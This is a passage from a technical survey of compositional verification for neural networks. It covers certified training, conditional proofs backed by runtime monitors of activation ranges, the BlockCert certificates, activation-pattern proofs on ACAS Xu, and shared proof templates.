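These results fit the trade-off. With P = 64, CoVeNN tightens too few limits in each round, so the assumption often stays too loose for the last part. With P = 256, it has to prove up to 512 limits per round at each cut, and the researchers report that it often ran out of time before proving the property. The best P therefore depends on the time limit, and a longer one might favour 256. Both settings include the full analysis of the last part, so the 12 proofs lost at P = 64 also show that tightening helps beyond that analysis.

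Changing F from 1/3 to 1/2 changed the number of proofs by only about one. The researchers conclude that refinement compensates for poorly placed candidates. This is plausible, because CoVeNN can repair a candidate that is too tight and tighten one that is too loose in a later round. But the change in F moves a candidate by only a sixth of the gap between the estimated and outer limits. The tests don't cover extreme values such as F = 0.05, where most candidates might be false, or F = 0.95, where a successful proof might barely tighten the box.

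The researchers chose these settings using the same 140 problems on which they report the results, so the difference of three or four proofs between P = 128 and P = 256 could disappear on other problems. The field's annual competition guards against this. According to Kaulen and colleagues, participants in 2025 chose their tools' parameters before the organisers published the final test sets.

### How far the results generalise

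CoVeNN and the other methods together proved 98 of the 140 properties. The other 42 are undecided, and nobody has shown any property in the evaluation to be false. Between 98 and 140 of the properties are therefore true, so CoVeNN with NeuralSAT proved between 68% and 97% of the true ones. If many of the undecided properties are false, better assumptions could add few proofs. The evaluation also can't measure how much time CoVeNN would spend on properties known to be false.

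The researchers deliberately built benchmarks that existing tools could not solve. They added blocks to a residual network from the competition and introduced the autoencoders as new benchmarks. They also tried two CPU-based verifiers, nnenum and Marabou, but neither solved any problems. The main result was nearly seven times as many proofs as NeuralSAT alone, but this ratio depends on the choice of networks and would have been lower with more small ones.

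The memory test with ten properties per network shows the same pattern. On the smaller classifiers, CoVeNN proved as many properties as NeuralSAT. On those with 12, 18 and 36 blocks, where NeuralSAT had run out of memory, CoVeNN proved seven, eight and six of the ten. These counts can't show how depth affects the method's success, because the properties were random and differed in difficulty.

All of these results come from CoVeNN's own developers. The publication list of Duong, the paper's first author, was last updated in February 2026 and includes two papers from that year. Their titles refer to dual perturbations and structural robustness, so neither appears to be a direct follow-up to CoVeNN.

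### Training a network to have narrow ranges

Another way to get a tight assumption is certified training, which trains the network so that even simple bounds on its intermediate values are narrow. This moves some of the work from the proof to the training, and it makes every later property of the same kind easier to prove.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* shows how much training can change a network's verifiability. The researchers trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. It classified 88.67% of unaltered test images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong attack that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. But a verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The researchers then trained a second network with the same architecture, adding interval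 propagation to the training objective. The verifier proved this network robust for 65.08% of test images, but accuracy on unaltered images fell to 79.21%.

Training with interval propagation alone penalises the network for the worst outputs that the bounds allow, including outputs that no input can produce. This keeps the ranges narrow but reduces accuracy. In practice, tighter bounds make training harder and lead to worse results. Researchers have instead developed methods that deliberately underestimate some of the ranges during training. Later proofs are still sound because the verifier calculates its own bounds on the finished network.

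SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), searches for an adversarial input and then calculates interval bounds only for a small box around it. The smaller box causes less error in the later layers.

TAPS, from Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, is closer to compositional verification because it cuts the network in two:

1. Calculate a box at the cut by interval propagation through the first part.
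2. Use gradient search inside this box to find the worst value of each class comparison in the second part.
3. Calculate the training loss from these values, and adjust both parts to reduce it.

The box overestimates the range of the first part, while gradient search may underestimate the worst output of the second. These errors partly cancel. On a small network, SABR's mean error in estimating the worst-case loss was one sixth that of interval propagation, and TAPS's was one fifth that of SABR.

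To train the first part, TAPS also needs a rule for how the worst point found by gradient search changes when a limit of the box moves. If a cut neuron has limits l and u, and its value at the worst point is z, TAPS gives the lower limit the weight

max(0, 1 − (z − l)/(0.5(u − l)))

The weight is 1 when z is at the lower limit and falls to 0 at the middle of the range. The upper limit has a corresponding weight. Training therefore moves the limits that are close to the worst points and leaves the others unchanged. This resembles selecting limits by their effect on the property, but it happens during training instead of during the proof.

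Later methods combine the two kinds of training in one objective. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on adversarial examples and the loss from interval propagation. CC-DIST and AD-CERT also train the network to imitate another network that is already robust in practice. CC-DIST copies that network's intermediate features, and AD-CERT copies its output probabilities. The table shows ordinary accuracy, then the share of images proved robust, as reported in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which introduces AD-CERT. STAPS is a version of TAPS that starts from a smaller input box, and the table gives the better result of the two.

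| Method | CIFAR-10, change of 2/255 | CIFAR-10, change of 8/255 | TinyImageNet, change of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
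| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

The newer methods clearly improve on plain interval propagation for small changes to the image, but for changes of 8/255 the share of proved images has risen by less than one percentage point.

Some of the reported progress may also come from better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave four methods the same tuning budget and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and proved robustness. Plain interval propagation performed much better than earlier papers had reported, and at 8/255 it still offered some of the best trade-offs. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images, which inflates the results. Every method did worse when they tuned it on separate images. Most of the table's figures for earlier methods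 come from CTBench, a benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues cite as an example of tuning on test images.

Their results also suggest that long proof attempts add little for networks trained this way. Reducing the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per CIFAR-10 image left the best trade-offs unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it cut the total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.

Certified training also exists for variational autoencoders, the networks for which CoVeNN relied most on refinement. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) reports a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, with changes of 8/255, in which SABR's small boxes reduced the ordinary error from 0.0062 to 0.0054 but the certified error only from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

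Certified training could make compositional verification easier, since a network with narrow ranges should need less refinement at its cuts. The main experiments on certified training use seven-layer networks, which verifiers can handle whole, while CoVeNN's classifiers are much deeper and use a training recipe from a general-purpose image library, so neither set of experiments tests the combination. Certified training can also reduce accuracy substantially, and it can't help someone who has to verify an existing network without retraining it.

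## Ranges recorded from data and checked while the network runs

The proofs described so far start from an input set that someone has written down, such as all images within ε of a photograph. For a self-driving car, the input set should contain every image its camera might capture, but nobody can describe that set with constraints on pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes recording the range of values that each neuron in a layer near the output takes on the training images. Only the layers after it are then verified, on the assumption that future values will stay within the recorded ranges. While the car drives, a monitor checks the values for each image and raises a warning if any fall outside their ranges.

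### Why pixel constraints don't work

The method is for direct perception networks, which turn a camera image into information a controller can use, such as the next point to steer towards. Training usually rescales pixel values to between 0 and 1, so the simplest input set is every image with values in that range. This set is far too broad because it includes random noise and images without texture. Cheng and colleagues report that verification from this set always produces counterexamples so unlike real images that experts reject them.

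Many safety requirements also apply only under certain conditions. In one of the paper's examples, the network should never output sharp left steering when the road bends sharply right. A person can see which way a road bends but can't express it as inequalities on pixel values. Local robustness avoids this problem, but a proof about one photograph doesn't apply to photographs of other bends.

### Assuming the recorded range

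With N1 and N2 again standing for the parts before and after the cut, the method has four steps:

1. Run N1 on the training images and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron at the cut. These limits form a box R.
2. Train a classifier h that takes the values at the cut and outputs 1 if the image meets the condition, such as a bend to the right, and 0 otherwise.
3. Ask a verifier whether any z in R has both h(z) = 1 and an undesired output N2(z).
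4. If there is no such z, accept the proof on the condition that a monitor checks whether N1(x) lies in R for every new image x.

Two lemmas support this approach. Both assume that h is always right:

- **Lemma 1.** If no combination of values at the cut gives both h(z) = 1 and an undesired output, the network is safe whenever the condition holds.
- **Lemma 2.** It is enough to check the values in a set S, as long as S contains N1(x) for every possible input x.

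Lemma 1 needs no bounds, but it covers so many values that the proof is likely to fail. Lemma 2 is the earlier proof rule with the classifier added to the second premise, and outer bounds can serve as S. The recorded box R doesn't meet the requirement in Lemma 2, because a new image may produce values outside the range recorded from the training images.

The result is therefore a conditional proof. For any image x, if N1(x) lies in R and h(N1(x)) = 1, the output is acceptable. The monitor has to check whether N1(x) lies in R for each image as the network runs, whereas a proof over a stated input set shows before deployment that every input in the set is safe. The conditional proof also doesn't predict how often the monitor's check will fail. If R is a very narrow box, the second part of the network is easy to verify, but the monitor may warn constantly.

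In the running example, the second part would again pass the check for the false property 0.9 − z1 > 0 with a recorded range of 0 to 0.8 for z1. But if x = −1, which violates this property, occurs in operation, the monitor now issues a warning. The same input also triggers a warning for property A, although that property is true.

A simpler safeguard, which requires no proof, would check the output directly and warn whenever h classifies the road as bending right and the network's output is to steer far left. With the conditional proof, though, the developers know in advance that this combination can't occur while the values stay in R. They can also use one monitor for every property they prove over the same box.

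### Replacing a written condition with a classifier

The classifier h takes the values at the cut as input, so the verifier can analyse it together with N2. If h wrongly accepts an image, the proof becomes harder because the verifier has to cover an irrelevant case. Wrongly rejecting an image leaves a relevant case out of the proof. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image meets the condition but h outputs 0, provided that none of the training images that h wrongly rejects leads to an undesired output.

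This probability can make the guarantee look stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images. If 10% of images show a right bend and h misses 5% of them, γ is only 0.5%, but the proof leaves out one in 20 of the right-bend images. γ also depends on how often each kind of road appears, so an estimate from motorway driving may not hold in a town.

### What the Audi study proved

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to a network developed by Audi that calculates a car's next waypoint and orientation. It runs as a hot standby, a backup that is ready to take over. The data came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany and included different weather conditions and lanes. The layers near the output used only ReLU and batch normalisation, which is a linear rescaling after training. The researchers could therefore use mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method that Sherlock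 also uses.

They conditionally proved that the network can't suggest steering to the far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove the stronger requirement that it never suggests steering straight ahead in such a bend. They suspect that the main reason is a limitation of the network. Another possible reason is that the recorded region still contained combinations of values that no image produces.

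The researchers couldn't train a useful classifier for some conditions. For example, a classifier for whether there was traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to layers near the output discarding information that the output doesn't need. A late cut leaves fewer layers to verify, but the network may already have discarded the information that h needs.

The lowest and highest values of each neuron were often not enough for a useful proof, so in some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. For five neurons, this adds four differences to the five ranges. A constraint on a difference can exclude combinations of values that a box allows, as it did for property B.

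Checking recorded differences takes little computation because the monitor needs only one subtraction per pair. But the order of neurons in a fully connected layer has no meaning, so the pairs that matter for a property may not be adjacent. Each additional constraint also adds another way for a legitimate image to trigger a warning. The researchers describe their evaluation as preliminary and don't report how often the monitor raised false alarms or the value of γ.

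### Legitimate inputs that trigger warnings

A legitimate image can fall outside the recorded range because the training data contained nothing similar, and this happens more often when the box covers many neurons. *Outside the Box* (2019), which introduced such box monitors for classifiers, treats false warnings as a sign that the monitor needs more training data.

Another option is to make the monitor more tolerant. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which ReLU neurons in a late layer are on, instead of their ranges. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 7.66% of validation images produced a combination that the monitor had not recorded. This fell to 0.6% when the monitor also accepted combinations that differed from a recorded one in up to two neurons, but the tolerant monitor missed more errors. The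 network misclassified 1.19% of the images, and the published figures imply that the strict monitor flagged about 69% of these errors and the tolerant one about 16%.

In a conditional proof, the verifier also has to cover every value the monitor accepts, so a more tolerant monitor makes the second part harder to verify.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) builds tolerance of small input changes into the recorded range. For each training image, the algorithm calculates outer bounds on the monitored neurons' values for all images whose pixels differ from it by at most Δ. The monitor then uses the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each neuron across all the training images, so it never warns about an image within Δ of a training image. In the running example, an ordinary monitor records z1 = 0.7 for the input x = −0.7. With Δ = 0.1,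 the robust monitor records the range from 0.6 to 0.8. The calculation can also start from an earlier hidden layer, in which case Δ limits the changes to that layer's values.

Cheng tested the monitors on a laboratory race track, with a network that generates waypoints from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms in 0.62% of normal cases, and the robust version reduced this to 0.125%. At ten images per second, this would mean an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16. The robust monitors detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary ones, but the paper gives no figures for this. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings at all.

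The robust range can also supply part of the missing first premise. If the calculation starts from the pixels, the range provably contains the cut values for every image within Δ of a training image. Verifying the second part on this range gives an ordinary proof for all those images, if h classifies them correctly. The conditional proof is needed only for images further away. Because interval bounds widen with depth, this may work only for a very small Δ.

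### Failures that look normal

A network can also fail while its values stay in the recorded range. The proof rules out violations of the verified property there, except in cases that h misses, but not other kinds of failure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between inputs that differ from the training data and inputs on which the network fails. A network may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

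Even recognising unfamiliar inputs can cause many false alarms. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) groups the training images of each class into clusters and records a separate box for each cluster. The monitor counts how many of the best-matching box's limits a new image breaks. The table shows the share of familiar images it wrongly flags when its threshold is set to detect 95% of unfamiliar ones. These figures are for a version that weights the counts by the network's class probabilities.

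| Network's training images | False alarms, very different unfamiliar images | False alarms, similar unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | 22.5% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-1K | 22.4% | 66.2% |

These rates are far higher than the 0.125% on Cheng's race track, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because Yahiaoui and colleagues fix the detection rate at 95%, while Cheng's is unknown.

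*RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) uses a single range for each neuron and counts how many neurons have values outside their ranges. The limits are usually the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values, so that a few extreme values don't determine the range. On 12 tabular datasets, the probability that an anomaly received a higher score than a normal input averaged at least 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the best other detector. Limits outside the recorded minimum and maximum caused the fewest false alarms but gave the weakest detection.

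A monitor that flags an input only when many neurons are out of range can't directly support a conditional proof, because the proof's assumption fails as soon as one neuron is out of range. In one test, Hinkamp and colleagues set the threshold at about 200 of 2,000 neurons. A developer would have to either warn at the first out-of-range neuron, which causes more false alarms, or verify the second part of the network for every combination of values that the monitor tolerates.

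*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests whether a network's internal values reveal its failures. The network detects road users with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A monitor learned from labelled examples to recognise when the network had missed a road user ahead, using summaries of the network's internal values over four successive frames. When set to detect 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor raised false alarms on 75.9% of the other frames. When set to detect only half, it still raised false alarms on 23.9%.

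They also tried measuring how far a frame's internal values were from those of error-free training frames. When this method detected 95% of the misses, its false-alarm rate was 87.4%. Neither method uses a recorded box, but the results suggest that many failures in this task produce normal-looking values inside the network.

### Responding to a warning

When the monitor warns, the conditional proof no longer applies to that image, so the car needs another safe way to act. Cheng suggests reducing the system's functions or driving more cautiously. Audi's network is a backup, so a warning may be manageable while the main system works, but not if the main system has already failed. Responding to a false alarm can also be dangerous, for example if the car brakes sharply on a motorway.

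An earlier warning would give the car more time. Yatbaz and colleagues found that a version of their monitor could predict misses half a second ahead about as well as it could detect current ones. They say this may be partly because misses often persist from one frame to the next. They present the monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not a safety guarantee by itself.

Developers can also use warnings to update the proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method for extending a proof when unfamiliar inputs appear in operation. The method reuses the sets of intermediate values from the old proof and checks whether the values from the larger input set still fit inside them. If they fit at one layer, the old proof still covers all later layers. With a recorded range, developers could widen it to include the new values and verify the second part of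 the network again.

### What BlockCert certifies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) uses recorded values to certify the blocks of transformers, the networks behind most language models. It copies each block into a form that a separate, simpler program can run. It then runs the original and the copy on the same recorded inputs and issues a certificate with the measured difference between their outputs. In all the experiments, the copies use the original weights, so the outputs differ only because of small numerical discrepancies between the two programs. A close match therefore shows that the second program reproduces the block's calculation, but it does not prove that the block behaves safely.

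Each certificate identifies the model, the prompts and the files, and records the largest and average errors. It also gives the share of tokens (the small pieces of text that the model processes) with an error below a threshold such as 0.01. Another measure is the share of the model's prediction loss that comes from tokens the replacement barely affects. In most experiments, Andric counts a block as certified if the first share is at least 94% and the second is at least 90%. Anyone with the files can recalculate these results.

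The certificate therefore covers one version of the model and the copying program on a fixed set of prompts. For TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the standard set has four prompts with 90 tokens in total, and a more varied set has ten prompts with 251 tokens. Andric calls the result "empirical local soundness", but it isn't soundness in the verification sense, because another prompt could produce a larger error. Five blocks that he tested on both sets stayed above the certification thresholds, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee the same result on other prompts.

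Andric also proves a theorem about the whole network and checks the proof in Lean, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. Suppose that block i and its copy differ by at most εi on every input, and that Li is a Lipschitz constant for both. For blocks numbered 0 to n − 1, the final outputs then differ by at most

the sum over i of εi · L(i+1) · L(i+2) · ... · L(n−1)

An error in one block can therefore grow by a factor of up to Lj in each later block j. The theorem requires the error bounds to hold for all inputs, but the certificates measure them only on recorded ones. The constants are also very large, with estimates from about 160,000 to 600,000 for five TinyLlama blocks, and parts of these estimates hold only within a limited region. If all 21 blocks after the first had a constant of 160,000, the first block's error of 0.002 alone would contribute more than 10^106 to the bound. The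 largest difference Andric observed inside the network was about 2.13.

Even a tight bound would show only that the copied network behaves like the original, which may be unsafe. The certificates don't limit the values that pass between blocks, and no monitor checks new prompts. To get a conditional proof like the one for Audi's network, developers would have to record ranges at the cuts, verify the later blocks over those ranges, and check that the values for every new prompt stay within them. As future work, Andric suggests certifying Lipschitz bounds for full blocks over boxes built from recorded values, which would be a step toward such a proof.

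## Activation patterns and reusable templates as intermediate constraints

An intermediate assumption can start from an activation pattern or a template instead of estimated or recorded ranges. An activation pattern fixes which neurons in a layer are on and which are off but leaves their exact values open. A template is a region of values at the cut for which the verifier has already proved the outputs safe. For each new set of inputs, the verifier then only has to prove that the values they produce at the cut stay inside that region.

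### Learning an activation pattern

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse et al., 2019) looks for patterns that guarantee a desired output, such as a particular class. A pattern lists some of the neurons in a layer and marks each as on (output above zero) or off (output exactly zero). The other neurons may be in either state.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers learn patterns from data. They use a decision tree, a classifier that sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no tests:

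1. Run the network on many inputs. For each one, record the state of every neuron in the layer and whether the output is the desired one.
2. Train a tree to predict the output from these states. Each branching point tests one neuron.
3. Follow every path through the tree that ends in the desired output. The neurons tested along the path, with their states, form a pattern.
4. Discard any pattern that also fits a recorded input with a different output.
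5. Sort the remaining patterns by how many inputs they fit, and ask a verifier to prove them.

In a small example from the paper, five inputs pass through a network whose first layer has two neurons. Two inputs turn the first neuron on and the second off, and both receive class 1, so this combination becomes a candidate pattern. Two others turn both neurons on but receive different classes, so their combination is not useful.

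A pattern that fits the data may still fail for other inputs. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the method makes the pattern stricter by adding every neuron that was in the same state for all the recorded inputs that match it. If the proof fails again, the method constrains the whole layer to the states that one of these inputs produces. If that fails too, it discards the pattern.

### How a pattern divides a proof

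For a pattern σ, the two premises of the proof rule become:

1. Every x in X fits σ.
2. Every input that fits σ leads to an output in G.

Premise 1 holds only if every neuron in σ is stable on X, meaning that it has the same state for every x in X. The pattern records the sign of each neuron's range but not its size.

An activation pattern sometimes has to be combined with bounds on the neurons' values. In the running example, suppose the cut comes directly after the two ReLU neurons, with a1 = ReLU(x) and a2 = ReLU(−x). Property A is then 1.2 − a1 − a2 > 0. The exact box fails because it allows a1 = 0.8 and a2 = 1 together. The pattern "a1 is off" excludes this combination but puts no upper limit on a2, and a2 = 1.5 would give −0.3. Adding the box's limit a2 ≤ 1 to the pattern keeps the output at or above 0.2, so the property holds.

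Gopinath and colleagues keep the missing information differently, by stating premise 2 over the network's inputs rather than over all possible values at the layer. The second proof still involves the earlier layers as a result. They also modified the verifier Reluplex to constrain neurons inside the network. Dividing a proof like this can save time, but it doesn't save memory the way CoVeNN's separate parts do.

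The pattern "a1 is off" also covers only the inputs from −1 to 0. The inputs from 0 to 0.8 need a separate proof that uses the pattern "a2 is off". In general, if a neuron is unstable on X, the proof must either leave it out of the pattern or split into two cases.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

The ACAS Xu system for unmanned aircraft uses 45 networks to choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Gopinath and colleagues analysed one of these networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, using 384,221 inputs with known labels. They aimed to prove that the network always advises "clear of conflict" in three regions of the input space.

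They learned patterns at every layer and, for each region, chose the one that fit the most recorded inputs. This was the same layer 5 pattern for all three regions. The table uses the corrected property definitions from a later version of the paper.

| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (feet) | 36,000 to 60,760 | 12,000 to 62,000 | Above 55,947.691 |
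| Its direction (radians) | 0.7 to 3.14 | 0.7 to 3.14, or −3.14 to −0.7 | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Its relative heading (radians) | −3.14 to −3.13 | −3.14 to −3.135 | −3.14 to 3.14 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 900 to 1,200 | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| Other aircraft's speed (feet per second) | 600 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |
| Recorded inputs that fit the pattern | 195 of 195 | 5,276 of 7,618 | 256 of 441 |
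| Direct proof with Reluplex | 31 minutes | Unfinished after 12 hours | About 5 hours |

For property 1, the learned pattern was too weak to guarantee the output, so the researchers strengthened it until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Reluplex then proved in five minutes that the pattern leads to "clear of conflict", and in two minutes that every input in the region fits the pattern. Together, the two proofs cover the whole region and took seven minutes, compared with 31 for the direct proof. The five-minute proof can be reused for another region with the same required output, which would need only a proof that its inputs fit the pattern.

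For properties 2 and 3, some recorded inputs in the region didn't fit the pattern, so premise 1 was false. The researchers used the pattern to divide the region into cases instead:

- For each recorded input that fit the pattern, they took the states of all neurons in the first five layers. They then proved the property for every input in the region that produces the same states. These checks ran in parallel and finished within an hour for property 2 and six minutes for property 3.
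- To cover the other inputs, they calculated a box of inputs inside each of these cases, divided the space outside the boxes into pieces, and checked the pieces in parallel. The longest check took 2 hours 10 minutes for property 2 and 1 hour 30 minutes for property 3.

Together the checks cover both regions completely, but each one runs from the inputs to the output, so the layer-5 pattern no longer acts as an intermediate assumption. The method is closer to branch and bound, with cases taken from data. The paper reports the time for the longest check but not the total, so the results don't show how much computation the division saved.

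### CoVeNN's developers on activation patterns

Duong and colleagues object that this approach requires someone to choose the layer by hand, depends on training data, and was tested only on small networks.

Gopinath and colleagues partly automated the choice of layer in the ACAS Xu proofs by comparing patterns from every layer. Learning the patterns took an average of 45 seconds per layer. Still, they say the right layer depends on the application, and they give no general rule for finding it.

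As with CoVeNN's estimates, poor training data can't make a proof wrong. Relying on training data is more of a practical problem in local robustness, where the region around a photograph probably contains no other training image. Sampling new inputs from the region would give the tree data to learn from.

Scale is the most serious objection. The ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, while the smallest network in CoVeNN's evaluation has 43,000. Gopinath and colleagues also learned patterns for a digit classifier at a layer with 4,608 neurons, but they checked these on 5,000 held-out images instead of proving them. Newer verifiers could handle larger networks than Reluplex, but the number of patterns would remain the main difficulty. The proof of property 1 needed almost every neuron in the layer to be stable. In a layer with thousands of neurons, many are likely to be unstable, and if the proof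 depends on the states of k of them, it may need up to 2^k patterns. Patterns are also harder to define for smooth activation functions, which have no clear off state.

### Conditions on hidden neurons as explanations

A proved pattern is a sufficient condition for a prediction, meaning that the network assigns the same class to every input that fits the pattern. The pattern can therefore also serve as an explanation. Many other explanation methods produce a heatmap of important pixels for one image and guarantee nothing about other images.

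A list of hidden neurons means little to a person. Gopinath and colleagues therefore add the states of all neurons in the earlier layers, which turns the condition into a set of linear inequalities on the inputs. A linear program then finds a box inside this set. In one such box for ACAS Xu, the network is guaranteed to output "clear of conflict". The box covers distances to the other aircraft from 31,900 to 37,976 feet, with limits on that aircraft's direction and on the drone's own speed. It also fixes the other aircraft's heading and speed to single values, so it covers a very thin slice of the input space. The researchers say that experts on the system validated properties found this way.

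Gopinath and colleagues call their layer patterns interpolants, a term from logic. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables they share. At a cut, let A be the condition that x lies in X and z = N1(x), and let B be the condition that N2(z) is unsafe. The formulas share only z, so an interpolant is a condition on z that satisfies both premises of the proof rule. But solvers normally derive an interpolant from a finished proof that A and B contradict each other, which here would be a proof about the whole network. Compositional verification is meant to avoid needing such a proof.

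In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use interpolants to explain predictions. They start from one example and generalise it to a larger set of inputs that provably receive the same class. Unlike a box, this set can capture relations between input features. To make the calculation manageable, they fix some hidden neurons to their states in the example. For other neurons, they guide the solver to try the example's states first. Fixing more neurons makes the problem easier but can shrink the set of inputs the explanation covers.

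In another experiment, Kolárik and colleagues treat the layers as successive steps of a process and search for conditions that relate the neurons in each layer. Such conditions could serve as intermediate assumptions that a box can't express. With some neurons fixed, the solver finished benchmarks it had previously timed out on. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept.

### Proving the second part once

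Some robustness problems require hundreds of similar proofs. A verifier has to check 729 positions to show that no change to a 2 × 2 patch can alter the class of a 28 × 28 image, and it normally analyses every layer again for each position. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) uses templates to avoid much of this repetition.

A template is a box at some layer k from which the verifier has proved the correct class. It satisfies premise 2 by construction. The method builds one in three steps:

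1. Use binary search to find a large ε for which the verifier can prove the class when every pixel changes by up to ε.
2. Calculate the region that these changes produce at layer k, and enclose it in the smallest possible box.
3. Scale the box around its centre, and search for the largest scale at which the verifier can still prove the class from layer k onwards.

The last step is necessary because the box is looser than the original region, so the proof may fail at full size.

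For each new query, such as one position of the patch, the verifier calculates bounds up to layer k and checks whether they lie inside the template. The check takes two comparisons per neuron. If the bounds lie inside, the query is proved. If they don't, the verifier continues through the remaining layers, so with the verifiers in the paper, the method still proves every query they could prove without templates.

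In the running example, a template for property A could be z1 from 0 to 1.19 and z2 from −1 to 0.8. For a new input set with x between −0.5 and 0.6, interval propagation gives z1 in [0, 1.1] and z2 in [−0.5, 0.6]. Both ranges lie inside the template, so the property holds and the second part needs no analysis. For the original input set, interval propagation gives an upper limit of 1.8 on z1, which exceeds the template's 1.19, so the check fails.

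A template can cover a query even when the two input sets hardly overlap. A patch can turn a black pixel white, which a small ε doesn't allow. Yet in a five-layer digit classifier with templates built from ε = 0.1, 61% of randomly chosen patch queries lay inside the template at layer 1, and 83% at layer 5. Fischer and colleagues suggest this happens because bounds loosen with depth, which makes the template larger, and because networks map similar images to increasingly similar values.

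### What shared certificates saved

On a digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons, one template at each of layers 2 and 3 covered 94% of the patch queries, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.10 seconds. On a CIFAR-10 network of the same size, templates covered 34% of the queries. The verifier could prove only 42% of all the queries on that network, so templates covered about four-fifths of the successful proofs. Across the four networks in the patch tests, Fischer and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.2 to 2 times.

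The gain was larger when the input set combined small rotations with changes in contrast and brightness. The researchers divided this set into smaller ones. With the finest division, a template covered 95% of the queries and reduced the time from 38.5 to 13.4 seconds.

Using more templates can help or hurt. For patches, four templates raised coverage by less than one percentage point and increased the total time to 3.49 seconds, longer than without any templates. For rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction, three templates covered 58.5% of the queries, compared with 38% for one, and verification was also faster with three.

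Templates can also carry over from one image to another. Fischer and colleagues built at most 25 templates per digit and layer from training images, then used them to verify test images for ε = 0.05. The templates covered 61% of the test images and reduced the verification time from 292 to 241 seconds, not counting the time spent building them.

In another version of this test, templates could include linear constraints as well as a box. When the verifier found a counterexample inside a proposed template, the method excluded that point with a plane perpendicular to the line joining it to the centre. This raised coverage to 65%, but the more complicated containment checks made verification slightly slower than with boxes alone.

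### When a template saves time

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examine how far these savings extend, starting with a formula for the speed-up. It applies to r queries on a network with L layers, each of which takes time ν to analyse. The m templates at layer k cover a share ρ of the queries. Building a template takes λ times as long as verifying one query, and checking one template takes time η.

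Without templates, the total time is rLν. With them, it is

λmLν + r(kν + ηm + (1 − ρ)(L − k)ν)

Dividing the original time by the new time gives the speed-up:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L)

The two positive fractions are the overhead of building and checking templates, and the last term is the work saved in the later layers. With L = 7, k = 2 and a total overhead of 0.1, verification is about 2.2 times as fast if the template covers 90% of the queries, but about 6% slower if it covers 5%. To break even, a template must cover 14% of the queries at layer 2 and 70% at layer 6, where only one layer remains to skip. Later layers usually have higher coverage but leave less work to skip, so the best layer is a balance between the two.

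### Why one template may not cover many queries

If a template contains a query's bounds, its range for each neuron is at least as wide. Any neuron that is unstable in the query is therefore unstable in the template too. A template that covers many queries has to include every unstable neuron from all of them:

Unstable(Q1) ∪ Unstable(Q2) ∪ ... ⊆ Unstable(T)

Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, and 20 of them are unstable in each of ten queries. If the same 20 are unstable every time, only those 20 may have to be unstable in the template. If a different 20 are unstable in each query, all 200 are unstable in the template, and the verifier will probably fail to prove the class from it. The same reasoning applies to any single box that must cover several input sets.

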